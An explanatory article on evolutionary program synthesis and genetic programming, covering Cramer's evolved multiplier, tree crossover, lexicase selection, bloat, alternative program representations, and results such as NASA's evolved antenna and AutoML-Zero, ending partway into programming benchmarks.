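# Programs that nobody wrote: evolutionary program synthesis and self-organising systems

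## What does it mean for a program to be produced but not written?

Evolutionary program synthesis is a family of methods in which a computer constructs programs by variation and selection. People supply a way of scoring programs. The computer generates many candidates, runs them, keeps the better ones, makes altered copies of those, and repeats the cycle until a candidate scores well enough or time runs out. In self-organising systems, many parts follow local rules, and ordered behaviour arises without a central plan. In both cases, no person designed the resulting procedure, whether it is a program or an internal code.

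Researchers have pursued the idea since the 1950s, and the newest systems use large language models to propose the changes. The author of an ordinary program can usually explain why a given line is there, but in an evolved program, whether early or recent, a line is there because the program's ancestors scored well. Sometimes the line does nothing and was inherited alongside lines that have an effect.

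### The vocabulary, on one small case

In 1985 Nichael Cramer of Texas Instruments had a computer construct programs that multiply two numbers. His five-page paper in Grefenstette's *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (1985) describes nearly every part of the method.

A *program* is a set of instructions that a computer can carry out. Cramer's language had five. INC adds 1 to a variable, ZERO sets a variable to 0, SET copies one variable into another, BLOCK runs two statements in order, and LOOP repeats a statement as many times as the value of some variable. A multiplication program in this language looks like this:

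```
ZERO V5
LOOP V3
    LOOP V4
        INC V5
```

If V3 holds 2 and V4 holds 3, the inner loop adds 1 to V5 three times and the outer loop runs the inner loop twice, so V5 ends at 6.

A *specification* describes what a program must do, but not how. For example, "for 2 and 3 return 6, for 4 and 5 return 20" is a partial specification of multiplication. *Program synthesis* is the automatic construction of a program from a specification such as examples, tests or a score. Cramer's system, for instance, used pairs of numbers and a scoring rule to produce nested loops.

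An *evolutionary algorithm* is a search that keeps a set of candidates, called the *population*, scores them, and varies the better ones to produce the next candidates. Each round of scoring and replacement is a *generation*. *Genetic programming* is an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are programs. Cramer's runs used a population of fifty programs.

The *evaluator* (some papers call it a verifier) is the code that runs a candidate and computes its fitness. Cramer's evaluator ran each program on several pairs of inputs and collected the final values of its variables. The *fitness function* is the rule that turns such behaviour into a score. Cramer's gave four levels of credit: a little if any variable had changed, more if some variable depended on an input, more still if an input was a factor of the result, and the most for the exact product. It also added a bonus for numbers that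 turned up in the intended variables and penalised long programs harshly. Langdon points out in *Genetic Programming entries for Nichael Lynn Cramer* that a score of this kind depends partly on what happens inside a program, not only on its answer.

*Selection* uses those scores to choose parents, so a program whose result contains an input as a factor tends to leave more descendants than one that ignores its inputs. *Mutation* changes a single parent, for instance by changing INC V5 to INC V4. *Crossover* makes a new program from parts of two parents, for example the clearing step of one and the double loop of the other.

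The score gives partial credit because blind search scales badly. In 1957 Richard Friedberg tried to produce working programs by altering machine instructions at random. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) put the number of errors before the first success at several hundred thousand, on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. By the same reckoning, a task made of two such tasks would take several hundred thousand times as long, perhaps a million computer hours. If one blind attempt in N gets a piece right, only one in N × N gets two independent pieces right together. A score that gives credit for the first piece alone lets the search keep it while looking for the second, and in the best case the number of attempts needed falls towards N + N.

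Cramer tested how much partial credit helped by comparing it with control runs in which every program got the same low score until it multiplied. With partial credit, the system produced multipliers 72% more often. He gave no counts of runs or successes, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. He also concluded from the controls that it is difficult *not* to produce multiplication in a language built around loops.

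The *representation* is the form in which the system stores and varies candidates, such as a tree, a list of instructions or source text. Cramer began with a flat list of integers, which a decoder read three at a time. The triple (4 5 9) meant "add 1 to V5", with the 9 ignored. Almost any list gave a legal program because the decoder used remainders. With five operators, a 9 in the operator's position counted as a 4, the code for INC, which adds 1. This avoided a problem with ordinary source text, where most random changes produce gibberish.

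Legal programs are not necessarily useful ones, though, and the flat list was fragile. Take the fragment 1 4 3, 4 5 9, which loops over another statement and then adds 1 to V5. Put a 0 in front and the decoder now reads 0 1 4, 3 4 5, which runs two unrelated statements and then sets V4 to zero. Cramer therefore moved to a nested form in which each statement contains the statements it governs. The multiplier above becomes

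```
(0 (3 5) (1 3 (1 4 (4 5))))
```

where 0 is BLOCK, 3 is ZERO, 1 is LOOP and 4 is INC. Crossover can now exchange whole branches, and a branch keeps its internal structure wherever it lands. The argument for the change is good, but the published evidence is thin: Langdon quotes a later remark that Cramer printed no evolutionary trials of the flat version and gave it up after some limited experiments.

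### Where selection comes from

A person wrote the score under which Cramer's programs competed, as is normal in genetic programming. This makes the purpose of the search explicit, at least as far as the score captures it.

Artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, often uses no fitness score. Self-copying programs share a computer's memory and processor time, and those that copy faster or keep their space longer become more common. Tierra, the biologist Thomas Ray's world of self-copying machine code, works this way. Survival in the shared environment still selects among the programs, but nobody decides beforehand what they should be good at, so "fitness" is only a description after the fact.

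Local rules can also produce order without selection. In a small example of *self-organisation*, each cell in a finite grid starts out black or white at random. The cells then update one at a time, each taking the majority colour of its neighbours, or keeping its own colour in a tie. Patches of solid colour soon form, although no cell reproduces or dies and no part of the program describes the patches. The process must eventually stop, because every change of colour reduces the number of neighbouring pairs with different colours, and that number cannot fall below zero.

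Humphrys's *Continuum of Autonomy* ranks these arrangements by how much of the design people leave to the machine. The scale starts with an explicit fitness function, followed by fitness that is implicit in the dynamics of an environment, and then by no fitness function or feedback at all. Further along, people design only the laws of physics of an artificial world, and at the far end even the laws evolve. Moving along the scale saves human work and might produce something nobody could have designed, but it also takes longer, is more likely to produce only something simple, and makes the result harder to analyse.

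This is a teaching sketch by Humphrys, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, and it has no measurements to support it. It also matches self-organisation only loosely, because its examples of machines without feedback are unsupervised learning (finding structure in unlabelled data) and "learning to learn". The trade-off it describes is still plausible, since a person who writes no score gives up the most direct way of specifying what the system is for.

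A *coding scheme* is a mapping between a system's internal states or signals and what they stand for in its work. In Cramer's scheme, for example, the integers (4 0 5) stand for "add 1 to V0". Cramer wrote that mapping himself, so anyone can look it up in his paper. In some self-organising systems, the mapping forms while the parts interact, and an observer has to work out what a signal stands for from the system's behaviour.

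### How this differs from neural networks and from generated code

Nobody writes a trained neural network line by line either. It consists of simple units that multiply each input by a number, called a weight, and add up the results. People choose the layout, and training adjusts the weights, sometimes billions of them, in small steps. The result is a large table of numbers, none of which is an instruction such as "repeat this". A network that has learned to multiply from examples stores that skill across its weights and may go wrong on numbers far outside its training range. The four lines above multiply any two positive whole numbers exactly, given enough time and memory, and a reader can see why.

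The usual search method is different too. A small change to a network's weight normally changes the output slightly, so a training procedure can calculate which direction improves the result. Instructions don't change gradually in this way, so there is no such direction to calculate. Cramer gives the example of a large program that opens with a BLOCK. If one mutation turns the BLOCK into a SET, the program loses every useful feature. An evolutionary algorithm instead runs complete candidates and compares them. The search method doesn't fully separate programs from networks, however, because researchers also use evolutionary algorithms to set the weights of networks. Evolving a network this way doesn't make it easier to read.

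Code that a language model writes in one attempt is another case of a program that no person typed. A language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text, including source code that people wrote. It generates code piece by piece, and the result is an ordinary program whose instructions a reader can follow. Unlike evolutionary synthesis, this process involves no population and no selection among rival versions, and the code may reach its user before anyone has run it. Its names, layout and habits also draw heavily on the work of human programmers. The same model can also be used inside an evolutionary loop, as in Google DeepMind's 2025 system AlphaEvolve, where its edits serve as mutations and an evaluator scores the results.

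### What people still write

Cramer did a good deal by hand. He removed GOTO, an instruction that jumps to another place in the program, from the language he started with. Without GOTO, the language can no longer express every computation, but every program in it eventually halts, so halting did not have to evolve. He wrote the decoder and the code that ran the decoded programs. He arrived at his four-level score after what he called "much experimentation". He added a time limit because nested loops that must eventually halt can still run for a very long time, and he stopped all runs at the thirtieth generation.

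The same parts are present where nobody writes a score, though they take other forms.

| What people write | Cramer's multiplier | Self-copying programs | The black and white grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Five operators on integer variables | Machine-like instructions, enough for a program to copy itself | Two colours, and the operation of changing colour |
| Interpreter | Code that decodes and runs the integers | A simulated processor | Code that updates the cells |
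| Evaluator or local rules | The four-rung score, length penalty and time limit | Rules for sharing memory and processor time | The majority rule |
| Stopping rule | Thirtieth generation | A fixed running time, or the experimenter's decision | No cell changes any more |

"Not written by people" therefore describes the procedure that comes out, but not the system as a whole. Each experiment has to be examined separately to determine how much of its success came from the search and how much from the hand-made parts around it. In Cramer's case, the controls suggest that a large share of the success came from the choice of language.

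### Origins, 1957 to 1992

Friedberg was a Harvard medical student when he ran his experiment on an IBM 704 in the summer of 1957, simulating a small computer called Herman together with a "teacher" and a "learner". His procedure, described in the first part of *A Learning Machine* (1958), tried many programs and, for each location in memory, favoured the instruction most often associated with success. But an instruction is rarely useful without the ones around it, and the machine took around a thousand times longer than pure chance. Friedberg said in The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* that the machine had solved its problems, "but I am not satisfied by the way it came about". In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) modified the machine and concluded from comparative runs that grading individual instructions can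 aid learning. That conclusion is hard to accept, since the modified machine still did slightly worse than chance. John Holland of the University of Michigan had more success with genetic algorithms, the subject of his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. These selected whole candidates from a population, typically strings of fixed length, and used crossover to combine parts of the successful ones. In 1985 Cramer applied this method to programs, using trees instead of strings. John Koza, who had studied at Michigan, turned it into a field with his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*. By then he and his colleagues had published evolved solutions to 81 problems, many of which had previously had their own specialised methods. He relied on tree crossover and kept mutation to a minimum so that nobody could mistake the results for random search.

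## How does genetic programming build a program from examples?

Koza's method starts from a list of inputs with their correct outputs and searches for a program that reproduces the list. Suppose the inputs are x = -1, 0, 1 and 2, and the correct outputs are 1, 1, 3 and 7. The system receives only these four pairs and has to find a formula that fits them, such as x² + x + 1. Researchers call this kind of search *symbolic regression*. It is one of the simplest uses of genetic programming, and the same steps produce more complicated programs.

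### Setting up the search

*A Genetic Programming Tutorial* lists five things a person has to specify before a run: the terminals, the functions, the fitness measure, the control parameters (such as the population size) and the rule for stopping.

Each program is a tree, with operations, called *functions*, where it branches and inputs and constants, called *terminals*, at the ends of the branches. Koza wrote the operation first, so (+ x 1) means x + 1. For the four examples, a sensible function set is +, -, × and ÷, and the terminals are x and some random constants. Some combination of these has to be able to solve the problem. They are enough for x² + x + 1, but no finite combination gives the exponential function exactly, so the search could only approximate it.

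The search cuts and joins trees at random, which can put any branch under any function. Every function therefore has to accept whatever the other functions and terminals return, a property that Koza called *closure*. Closure requires compatible types, so an ordinary "if", which needs a true-or-false test, doesn't fit among functions that return numbers. A version that does fit is "if a < b then c, otherwise d", which takes four numbers and returns one. Closure also requires functions to avoid run-time errors, so "protected" division returns 1 when the divisor is 0. Anyone who copies an evolved formula into other software has to copy this rule too, or the formula may fail.

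The first population consists of random trees. The *full* method picks only functions until a branch reaches a set depth, and then picks terminals, so all branches are equally long. The *grow* method picks from both functions and terminals, so some branches end early. Koza made half of the trees each way, over a range of depth limits, to get a mixture of sizes and shapes.

To measure fitness, the evaluator runs each tree on every example and adds up the absolute differences between its outputs and the correct ones. Lower is better, and 0 is a perfect score.

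### A run on four examples

Suppose the population contains tree A, which is (+ x 1), and tree B, which is (+ (* x x) 1).

| x | Target | A: x+1 | A's error | B: x·x+1 | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | | | 6 | | 4 |

The system now chooses parents by *tournament selection*. For each parent, it draws a few programs at random and takes the one with the lowest total error. B beats A if they meet in a tournament, but A can still win against worse programs. Suppose one tournament selects B and another selects A.

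*Subtree crossover* picks a random point in each parent, removes the branch at that point from a copy of one parent, and puts a copy of the other parent's branch in its place. Here it removes the constant 1 from B and inserts the whole of A:

```
B:      (+ (* x x) 1)
A:      (+ x 1)
child:  (+ (* x x) (+ x 1))
```

The child computes x·x + (x + 1), which gives 1, 1, 3 and 7, so its error is 0. B supplied the square and A supplied the rest, though neither was close to a solution on its own.

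*Subtree mutation* replaces a random branch with a newly generated one. It could also have solved this problem, but only if the generator had happened to produce x + 1 or an equivalent. *Point mutation* swaps a single function or terminal for another of the same kind. Changing the × in B to + gives x + x + 1, whose errors are 2, 0, 0 and 2. The total error is still 4, although the new program gets two examples exactly right and B gets only one.

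A traditional setup makes about 90% of the children by crossover and roughly 1% by mutation, and copies the rest unchanged from the previous generation. Many later systems use much more mutation. A run with 500 programs, 50 generations and 20 examples requires half a million program executions, so evaluation usually takes most of the computing time.

The run stops when a program's error falls below a chosen threshold or when it reaches the generation limit, and it returns the best program it found. Zero error on four points doesn't guarantee that the program is the intended formula. Adding (x+1)·x·(x-1)·(x-2) to the child leaves its score unchanged, because this product is 0 at all four points. At x = 3, however, the new program gives 37 instead of 13.

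### Why most crossovers don't help

The successful crossover was a lucky one. B has five points where a branch can come out, and A has three branches that can go in, so there are fifteen possible children. Their total errors are:

| Removed from B | x+1 inserted | x inserted | 1 inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole tree | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| x·x | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| The left x | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The right x | 0 | 4 | 6 |
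| The constant 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Three children are perfect, five are as good as B, and seven are worse. The chances also depend on how the system picks the crossover points. Koza suggested picking functions 90% of the time and terminals 10% of the time, because otherwise many crossovers would swap only single terminals. Under that rule, the chance of a perfect child here falls from 20% to 9%, since every perfect child requires a cut at one of B's terminals.

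The table also shows why crossover often damages programs. The branch x + 1 helps when it replaces the constant or either x, but when it replaces x·x it removes the square that made B better than A. As with Friedberg's single instructions, the value of a branch depends on the code around it, and crossover selects cut points without taking that code into account. A good program is also easier to spoil than a bad one, because more of its parts already do something useful and fewer changes would improve it.

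Larger experiments support this. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites several studies in which crossover and mutation lowered fitness more often than they raised it, while a large share of crossovers left it unchanged. One way to deal with this is offspring selection, which *On the Success Rate of Crossover Operators for Genetic Programming* (2013) examines. The system keeps producing children and admits only those that are better than their best parent. This keeps damaged programs out of the next generation, but the system still has to run each child before rejecting it.

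### Lexicase selection

Tournament selection sees only the total error. Consider three programs with these errors on four cases:

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| R | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Q has the lowest total and wins every tournament it enters, although it gets no case right. P and R each solve half of the problem exactly.

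*Lexicase selection* compares programs one case at a time instead of adding up their errors. To choose each parent, it puts the cases in a random order and starts with the whole population. It keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first case, then only the best of those on the next case, and so on until one program remains. If several programs survive all the cases, it picks one of them at random. Among P, Q and R, only P has error 0 on cases 1 and 2, and only R has error 0 on cases 3 and 4. The first case therefore always leaves either P or R, so each is chosen half of the time and Q is never chosen.

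The benefit is clearest when a problem has two kinds of input. Suppose cases 1 and 2 use negative numbers and cases 3 and 4 use positive ones. The program "if x < 0 then P, otherwise R" is then right on all four, and crossover could assemble it from branches of P and R. Q might be a decent compromise, but it contains no complete solution for either kind of input that crossover could pass on.

*Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector, 2019) describes a run in which the first generation to solve the problem contained 45 solutions, all children of the same parent. That parent was in the worst quarter of its generation by total error, and the grandparent was nearly the worst program in its own generation.

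A tournament would hardly ever have chosen such programs. With P programs in the population and t entrants in each tournament, the chance of selecting the program ranked i (1 is the best) is

p(i) = ((P - i + 1)^t - (P - i)^t) / P^t,

if there are no ties. The first term counts the draws in which all entrants rank i or worse, and the second removes those in which all of them rank worse than i. With seven entrants, a program from the worse half can win only if all seven come from that half, which happens with probability (1/2)^7, or about 0.8%. In Helmuth and colleagues' runs, the measured rate was 3.3% because many programs had tied totals. For lexicase selection it was 7.9%.

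To test whether parents with poor total error matter, Helmuth and colleagues barred them from reproducing. They used eight programming problems based on textbook exercises, with populations of 1,000, and varied the share of programs allowed to reproduce from 10% to 100%. Lexicase selection found fewer solutions as the filter got stricter. This relationship was significant on all eight problems for lexicase selection and on none for tournament selection. Lexicase selection only picks programs that are best on at least one case, so the parents the filter removed were specialists.

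The filter usually also made the population less diverse, which might explain part of the loss. But on the problem of averaging a list of numbers, a stricter filter increased diversity over most of the range, and the success rate still fell. This suggests that the specialists contribute something beyond diversity. Helmuth and colleagues leave open the question of how crossover turns them into a program that handles every case.

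*Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) notes that lexicase selection has beaten tournament selection on standard collections of program synthesis problems. The known weaknesses of lexicase selection are that it is slow and that it can reject programs that do fairly well on every example but are not the best on any.

La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017), in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection*, analyse a population of five programs. One ties for the lowest average error, but lexicase selection can never choose it. It shares the best error on one case, but on each of the other cases, one of the programs it tied with on that case does better. The problem gets worse when errors are decimal numbers, because exact ties become rare and the first case alone usually determines which program is selected. A program that is off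 by 0.001 on that case loses to one off by 0.0009, however well it does on the others.

*Epsilon-lexicase selection* addresses this by also keeping programs that are close to the best. The tolerance for each case is the median distance of the programs' errors from their median error:

ε = median(|e - median(e)|).

In the example, the errors on case 1 are 0, 4 and 9. Their median is 4 and the distances from it are 4, 0 and 5, so ε is 4. Q therefore passes case 1, and by the same calculation it passes every other case. P fails cases 3 and 4, and R fails cases 1 and 2. In the original version of the method, Q therefore goes from never being the parent to always being the parent. Three programs are far too few to give a sensible tolerance, but the example shows how much the balance between specialists and compromises depends on it.

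This method is slow because choosing a single parent may require comparing every program on every case. With N programs and T cases, selecting N parents takes up to T × N² comparisons, whereas tournament selection needs work proportional to T × N. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Zhang, 2026) lists several attempts to get similar results with less computation, including batch tournaments, which score programs on small groups of cases.

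Down-sampling, which uses a different subset of the training cases in each generation, may be an even simpler fix. In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) combined it with tournament selection, using 10% of the cases at a time. On symbolic regression, this performed about as well as epsilon-lexicase selection and ran much faster. A likely reason for the good performance is that a small sample sometimes contains only cases that a specialist handles well. If a generation uses only cases 1 and 2, for example, P has a total error of 0 and beats Q.

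Geiger and colleagues tested three synthetic problems and four small real datasets, with 30 runs per setting. Down-sampling helped most on problems with many input variables and sometimes slightly worsened results on those with few. These findings are a good reason to try down-sampling first in symbolic regression, but they apply less to programs with loops and branches, which can handle one kind of input perfectly and fail completely on another.

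### Bloat

After some generations, the programs in a run often start to grow quickly while their scores barely improve. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes a standard definition of this *bloat* as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". Growth isn't always bloat, since the child of A and B needed seven nodes (functions and terminals) where B had five. But large programs take longer to run and are harder to read, and much of their extra code often has no effect.

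Researchers call such ineffective code *introns*, after the stretches of DNA that cells cut out before making a protein. For example, the perfect child can acquire an extra branch:

```
(+ (+ (* x x) (+ x 1))
   (* (- x x) D))
```

Since x - x is 0, the branch D can contain anything without changing the output. If D has 36 of the program's 48 nodes, a crossover point chosen uniformly at random has a three in four chance of falling inside D, where the crossover is harmless. In the seven-node version, every crossover point is in working code.

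This suggests that introns spread because they protect the offspring of programs that contain them. When most changes are harmful, a program that crossover rarely affects produces more offspring as good as itself. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* mentions that removing the introns in each generation made the search perform significantly worse, which fits this account. The same protection also makes programs harder to improve.

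Another explanation is *removal bias*. Ineffective code tends to sit in small branches far from the root, and crossover can replace one of these with a branch of any size without harm. The inserted branch is larger on average, so harmless crossovers tend to lengthen programs.

Programs might also grow simply because there are far more long programs than short ones. Above a certain size, the share of programs with a given score hardly changes with length, so most of the programs with that score are long. A search that has found a good score and can't improve on it will then drift towards longer programs.

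The *crossover bias* explanation starts from the fact that crossover alone doesn't change the average size of programs, because on average it inserts as much as it removes. If ℓ is a program size and p(ℓ) is the probability that selection picks a parent of that size, the expected average size in the next generation is

Σ ℓ × p(ℓ).

Children produced by crossover have the same average size as the selected parents, but their sizes are spread differently, and many are tiny. For example, A and B have three and five nodes, an average of four. If either parent can receive the branch, there are thirty possible children, which also average four nodes. Five of them have only one node, and all five have larger errors than both parents. If selection removes those five, the rest average 4.6 nodes. This can happen in every generation, so programs can keep getting longer even if no intron protects them.

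Evidence from one long run supports the idea that small programs are at a disadvantage. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) looked at 6,695 children that scored below the maximum although both parents had reached it. In 90% of these cases, the first parent was smaller than the population average. This fits crossover bias. It also fits protection by introns, because a small program with a perfect score has little room for code that doesn't matter. The explanations are compatible, and several may apply in the same run. All of them need selection. In an early experiment that *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* cites, programs grew faster under stronger selection and did not bloat when the system ignored fitness.

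The simplest way to control program growth is to limit size or depth. This can backfire if the system replaces an oversized child with a copy of its parent. Parents near the limit have oversized children more often, so the system copies them more often, and the population fills up with programs just below the limit. Discarding the child and trying again avoids this.

*Parsimony pressure* adds a penalty for length to the error, so that the score becomes error + c × size. Choosing c is difficult. With c = 1, the perfect seven-node program scores 7 and beats A and B, which both score 9. With c = 2, it scores 14 and loses to a program consisting only of the constant 1, which ignores its input but scores 10 (an error of 8 plus a penalty of 2). *Lexicographic parsimony pressure* avoids having to choose c by comparing sizes only when two programs have the same error, so it has little effect when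 exact ties are rare.

Genetic programming can also treat error and size as separate goals. A *Pareto tournament* favours programs for which no rival is better on one goal and at least as good on the other. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) compared this method with epsilon-lexicase selection. The lexicase variant gave better results on ten datasets and worse results on two, but the Pareto tournament was much faster, partly because it produced smaller programs that were quicker to evaluate.

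Other methods change the variation step. Size-fair crossover, for instance, prevents the inserted branch from being much larger than the one it replaces. Down-sampling also limits growth. In Geiger and colleagues' synthetic problems, ordinary tournament selection produced trees up to four times as large as epsilon-lexicase selection did, and down-sampling removed most of the difference.

### Other ways to store a program

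Trees are easy to cut and join, but a tree that needs the same intermediate result twice has to contain the code for it twice, and closure pushes all the functions towards a single data type. Four other representations handle some of these problems better.

**Linear genetic programming** stores a list of instructions that read and write a few numbered memory cells called registers. One program for x² + x + 1 is:

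```
r1 = x * x
r1 = r1 + x
r1 = r1 + 1
```

Cramer's flat lists broke when an inserted number shifted all the later ones. Linear systems avoid this by cutting only between whole instructions. Their main advantage is speed, because processors also work through lists of instructions, and some systems evolve machine code that runs without an interpreter. Linear programs can also reuse results easily. Squaring a register three times turns x into x⁸, whereas a tree built from multiplications needs seven of them. If the list has no loops or jumps, a single pass can find the instructions that don't affect the output and remove them before the program runs. However, an instruction inserted early in the list may overwrite a register that a later one needs.

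**Cartesian genetic programming** stores a network of operations. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) describes its programs as fixed-length lists of numbers that encode a graph without loops, laid out on a grid. Each node has a function and the positions of its inputs. With x at position 0 and the constant 1 at position 1, a program might be:

```
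node 2:  *  0 0     x*x
node 3:  +  0 1     x+1
node 4:  +  2 3     x*x + x+1
node 5:  *  3 3     (x+1)*(x+1)
output:  4
```

Node 3 feeds both node 4 and node 5, so the program stores x + 1 only once. This suits circuits, where one signal often goes to several places. The fixed length also strictly limits the program's growth, but a person has to choose the maximum size in advance. Node 5 currently has no effect on the output, but mutations can still change it, and a single later mutation that switches the output from node 4 to node 5 would bring it into use. The search can therefore build up new code without disturbing the working part.

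**Grammatical evolution** separates the stored form from the programming language. It stores a string of integers, and a grammar turns the string into a program. A small grammar could have these rules:

```
E:   0 = E + E    1 = E * E    2 = V
V:   0 = x        1 = 1
```

Decoding starts from E and always replaces the leftmost symbol. As in Cramer's decoder, a remainder determines which option to use, here the one left after dividing the next integer by the number of options. The string 6 5 4 8 3 decodes as follows:

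| Integer | Symbol to replace | Remainder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | E, three options | 0 | E + E |
| 5 | E, three options | 2 | V + E |
| 4 | V, two options | 0 | x + E |
| 8 | E, three options | 2 | x + V |
| 3 | V, two options | 1 | x + 1 |

The same search can produce programs in a different language if the grammar is changed, and every string that decodes completely gives a grammatical program. Crossover and mutation only have to handle integers, but their effects are uneven. Changing the 6 to 9 does nothing, because the remainder is still 0. Changing it to 7 gives x * 1. Changing it to 8 turns the first E into V, so the 5 now chooses between x and 1, the program becomes 1, and the last three integers are unused. A small change near the start can alter the meaning of everything after it, much as in Cramer's flat lists.

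**PushGP** evolves programs in Push, a language designed for evolution, and it is the system that Helmuth and colleagues used in their study of specialists. Push has a separate stack for each type of data, such as integers, text and true-or-false values. A stack is a pile on which the last item added is the first to come off. Each instruction takes its inputs from the stacks of the right types and puts its result on the stack for its own type. The program

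```
3 "cat" length +
```

puts 3 on the integer stack and "cat" on the text stack. The instruction `length` then removes "cat" and adds its length, 3, to the integer stack, and + replaces the two integers with 6. If a stack holds too few items for an instruction, the instruction does nothing. Random changes can therefore mix text, numbers and lists without causing type errors, which makes Push well suited to the kinds of tasks in programming textbooks. One drawback is that a person reading an evolved Push program has to keep track of several stacks at once to work out where each value came from.

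## What did evolved programs achieve before language models?

Between the early 1990s and about 2022, evolutionary algorithms produced designs, formulas and small algorithms that matched expert work on narrow problems. In general programming, they solved little beyond exercises for beginners.

### Matching human experts

Koza called a result *human-competitive* if it met at least one of eight criteria. The result could match or improve on a patented invention, equal a finding that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted as new, or merit publication regardless of how it was produced. It could also equal an entry in an archive maintained by experts, the latest human solution to a problem whose solutions had repeatedly improved, or something its field once considered an achievement. Finally, it could solve a problem of indisputable difficulty or hold its own in a regulated contest against people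 or human-written programs.

Since 2004, a yearly competition nicknamed the Humies has awarded prizes on this basis. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (2010), Koza counted at least 76 such results, in fields from analogue circuits and lenses to quantum computing. The criteria apply only to the result, not to how much people contributed by choosing the building blocks and the score.

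Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden won a gold award in the first year for an antenna designed for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission with three small satellites. One of their two algorithms stored each antenna as a program, a tree of construction commands such as "extend the wire by this length" and "turn by this angle". Running the program produced a bent wire. Simulation software then calculated how well the wire would radiate in the required directions and how much of the signal would reflect back into the transmitter. The fitness function combined these figures.

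In ground tests, a pair of antennas with an early evolved design reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair the contractor had designed by hand. NASA then changed the planned orbit, which changed the requirements. The team adjusted the fitness function and had new designs in less than a month. The satellites carried one of these designs into space in March 2006. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2011) calls it the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

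Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University used symbolic regression to look for physical laws. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), they tracked the motion of oscillating masses and pendulums and searched for quantities that stay constant. The difficulty is that many formulas are constant for uninteresting reasons. For a frictionless pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity ω, a multiple of the energy is

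f = ½ω² - k cos θ,

where k depends on the pendulum's length and on gravity. This stays constant during a swing, but so does sin²θ + cos²θ, which is 1 for any angle and describes nothing about pendulums.

Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored a formula by how well it predicted the change in one measured quantity relative to another. If f is constant, then

dω/dθ = -(∂f/∂θ) / (∂f/∂ω) = -k sin θ / ω,

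and the evaluator can compare this slope with the one in the tracking data. For sin²θ + cos²θ both derivatives are 0, so the formula predicts nothing and gets no credit.

The search recovered known energy laws and equations of motion, including the energy law of a chaotic double pendulum. This took 30 to 40 hours on 32 processor cores, but only 7 to 8 hours when the researchers seeded the search with terms from simpler systems. They said the method needed no prior knowledge of physics, but Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer argued in a 2012 comment that the score implicitly contained Hamilton's equations and Newton's second law. People also chose the variables and had to recognise the meaningful formulas on the short list that the search returned. The experiment still shows that evolution can find a compact law in noisy measurements when the score rules out trivial ones.

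### Evolving a learning algorithm

In automated machine learning, a computer usually arranges parts that experts designed. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started instead from empty programs and 65 operations of the kind that people learn by high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. Each candidate program had three parts. *Setup* prepared the memory, *Predict* turned an input into an answer, and *Learn* used the correct answer to adjust the memory. The evaluator trained each candidate on some labelled examples and tested its predictions on others.

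The search repeatedly chose a parent in a tournament of about ten programs, copied it, usually mutated the copy, and removed the oldest program from the population. A mutation inserted or deleted an instruction, changed one of its arguments, or rewrote a whole part at random. Early trials of crossover didn't help.

In a preliminary test, small neural networks with random weights supplied the correct answers. The search found the same type of network, with this Predict part:

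```
v6 = dot(m1, v0)
v7 = maximum(0, v6)
s1 = dot(v7, v4)
```

The first line multiplies the inputs by a table of weights, the second replaces negative values with 0, and the third applies a second set of weights. The Learn part has eight more instructions, which correct the weights and amount to backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. But for this test the researchers had allowed only the operations that such networks need and had fixed each part at its length in a known solution.

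The main experiment dropped those restrictions and used pairs of categories from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs. The best evolved algorithm correctly classified 84.06% of images not used in the search. After tuning with the same total amount of computation, a two-layer neural network reached 82.22%, and logistic regression, a simpler standard method, reached 77.65%. The evolved algorithm combined several known techniques, such as adding noise to the inputs and accumulating weights during training. It was still far less accurate than the best image classifiers of the time, because the search space couldn't express some of their essential parts.

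The search also adapted algorithms to the task. With 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs produced algorithms that add noise inside the network, which can stop it from memorising its data. None of the 30 runs with 800 examples did.

Real and colleagues had to edit the evolved programs by hand. A program might, for example, compute its learning rate (the size of its corrections) from a formula that happened to work on the tasks used in the search but failed on others. They had to find such formulas and replace them with constants that they could tune.

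### Textbook programming tasks

The standard tests for ordinary programming are two benchmark suites. One of them, *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015), has 29 tasks from introductory programming material, including finding the median of three numbers, replacing spaces with line breaks, and translating words into pig Latin. Each run receives between 25 and 200 examples. It succeeds only if its program gets all of them right and also passes a held-out test, made up of further cases not used in the search.

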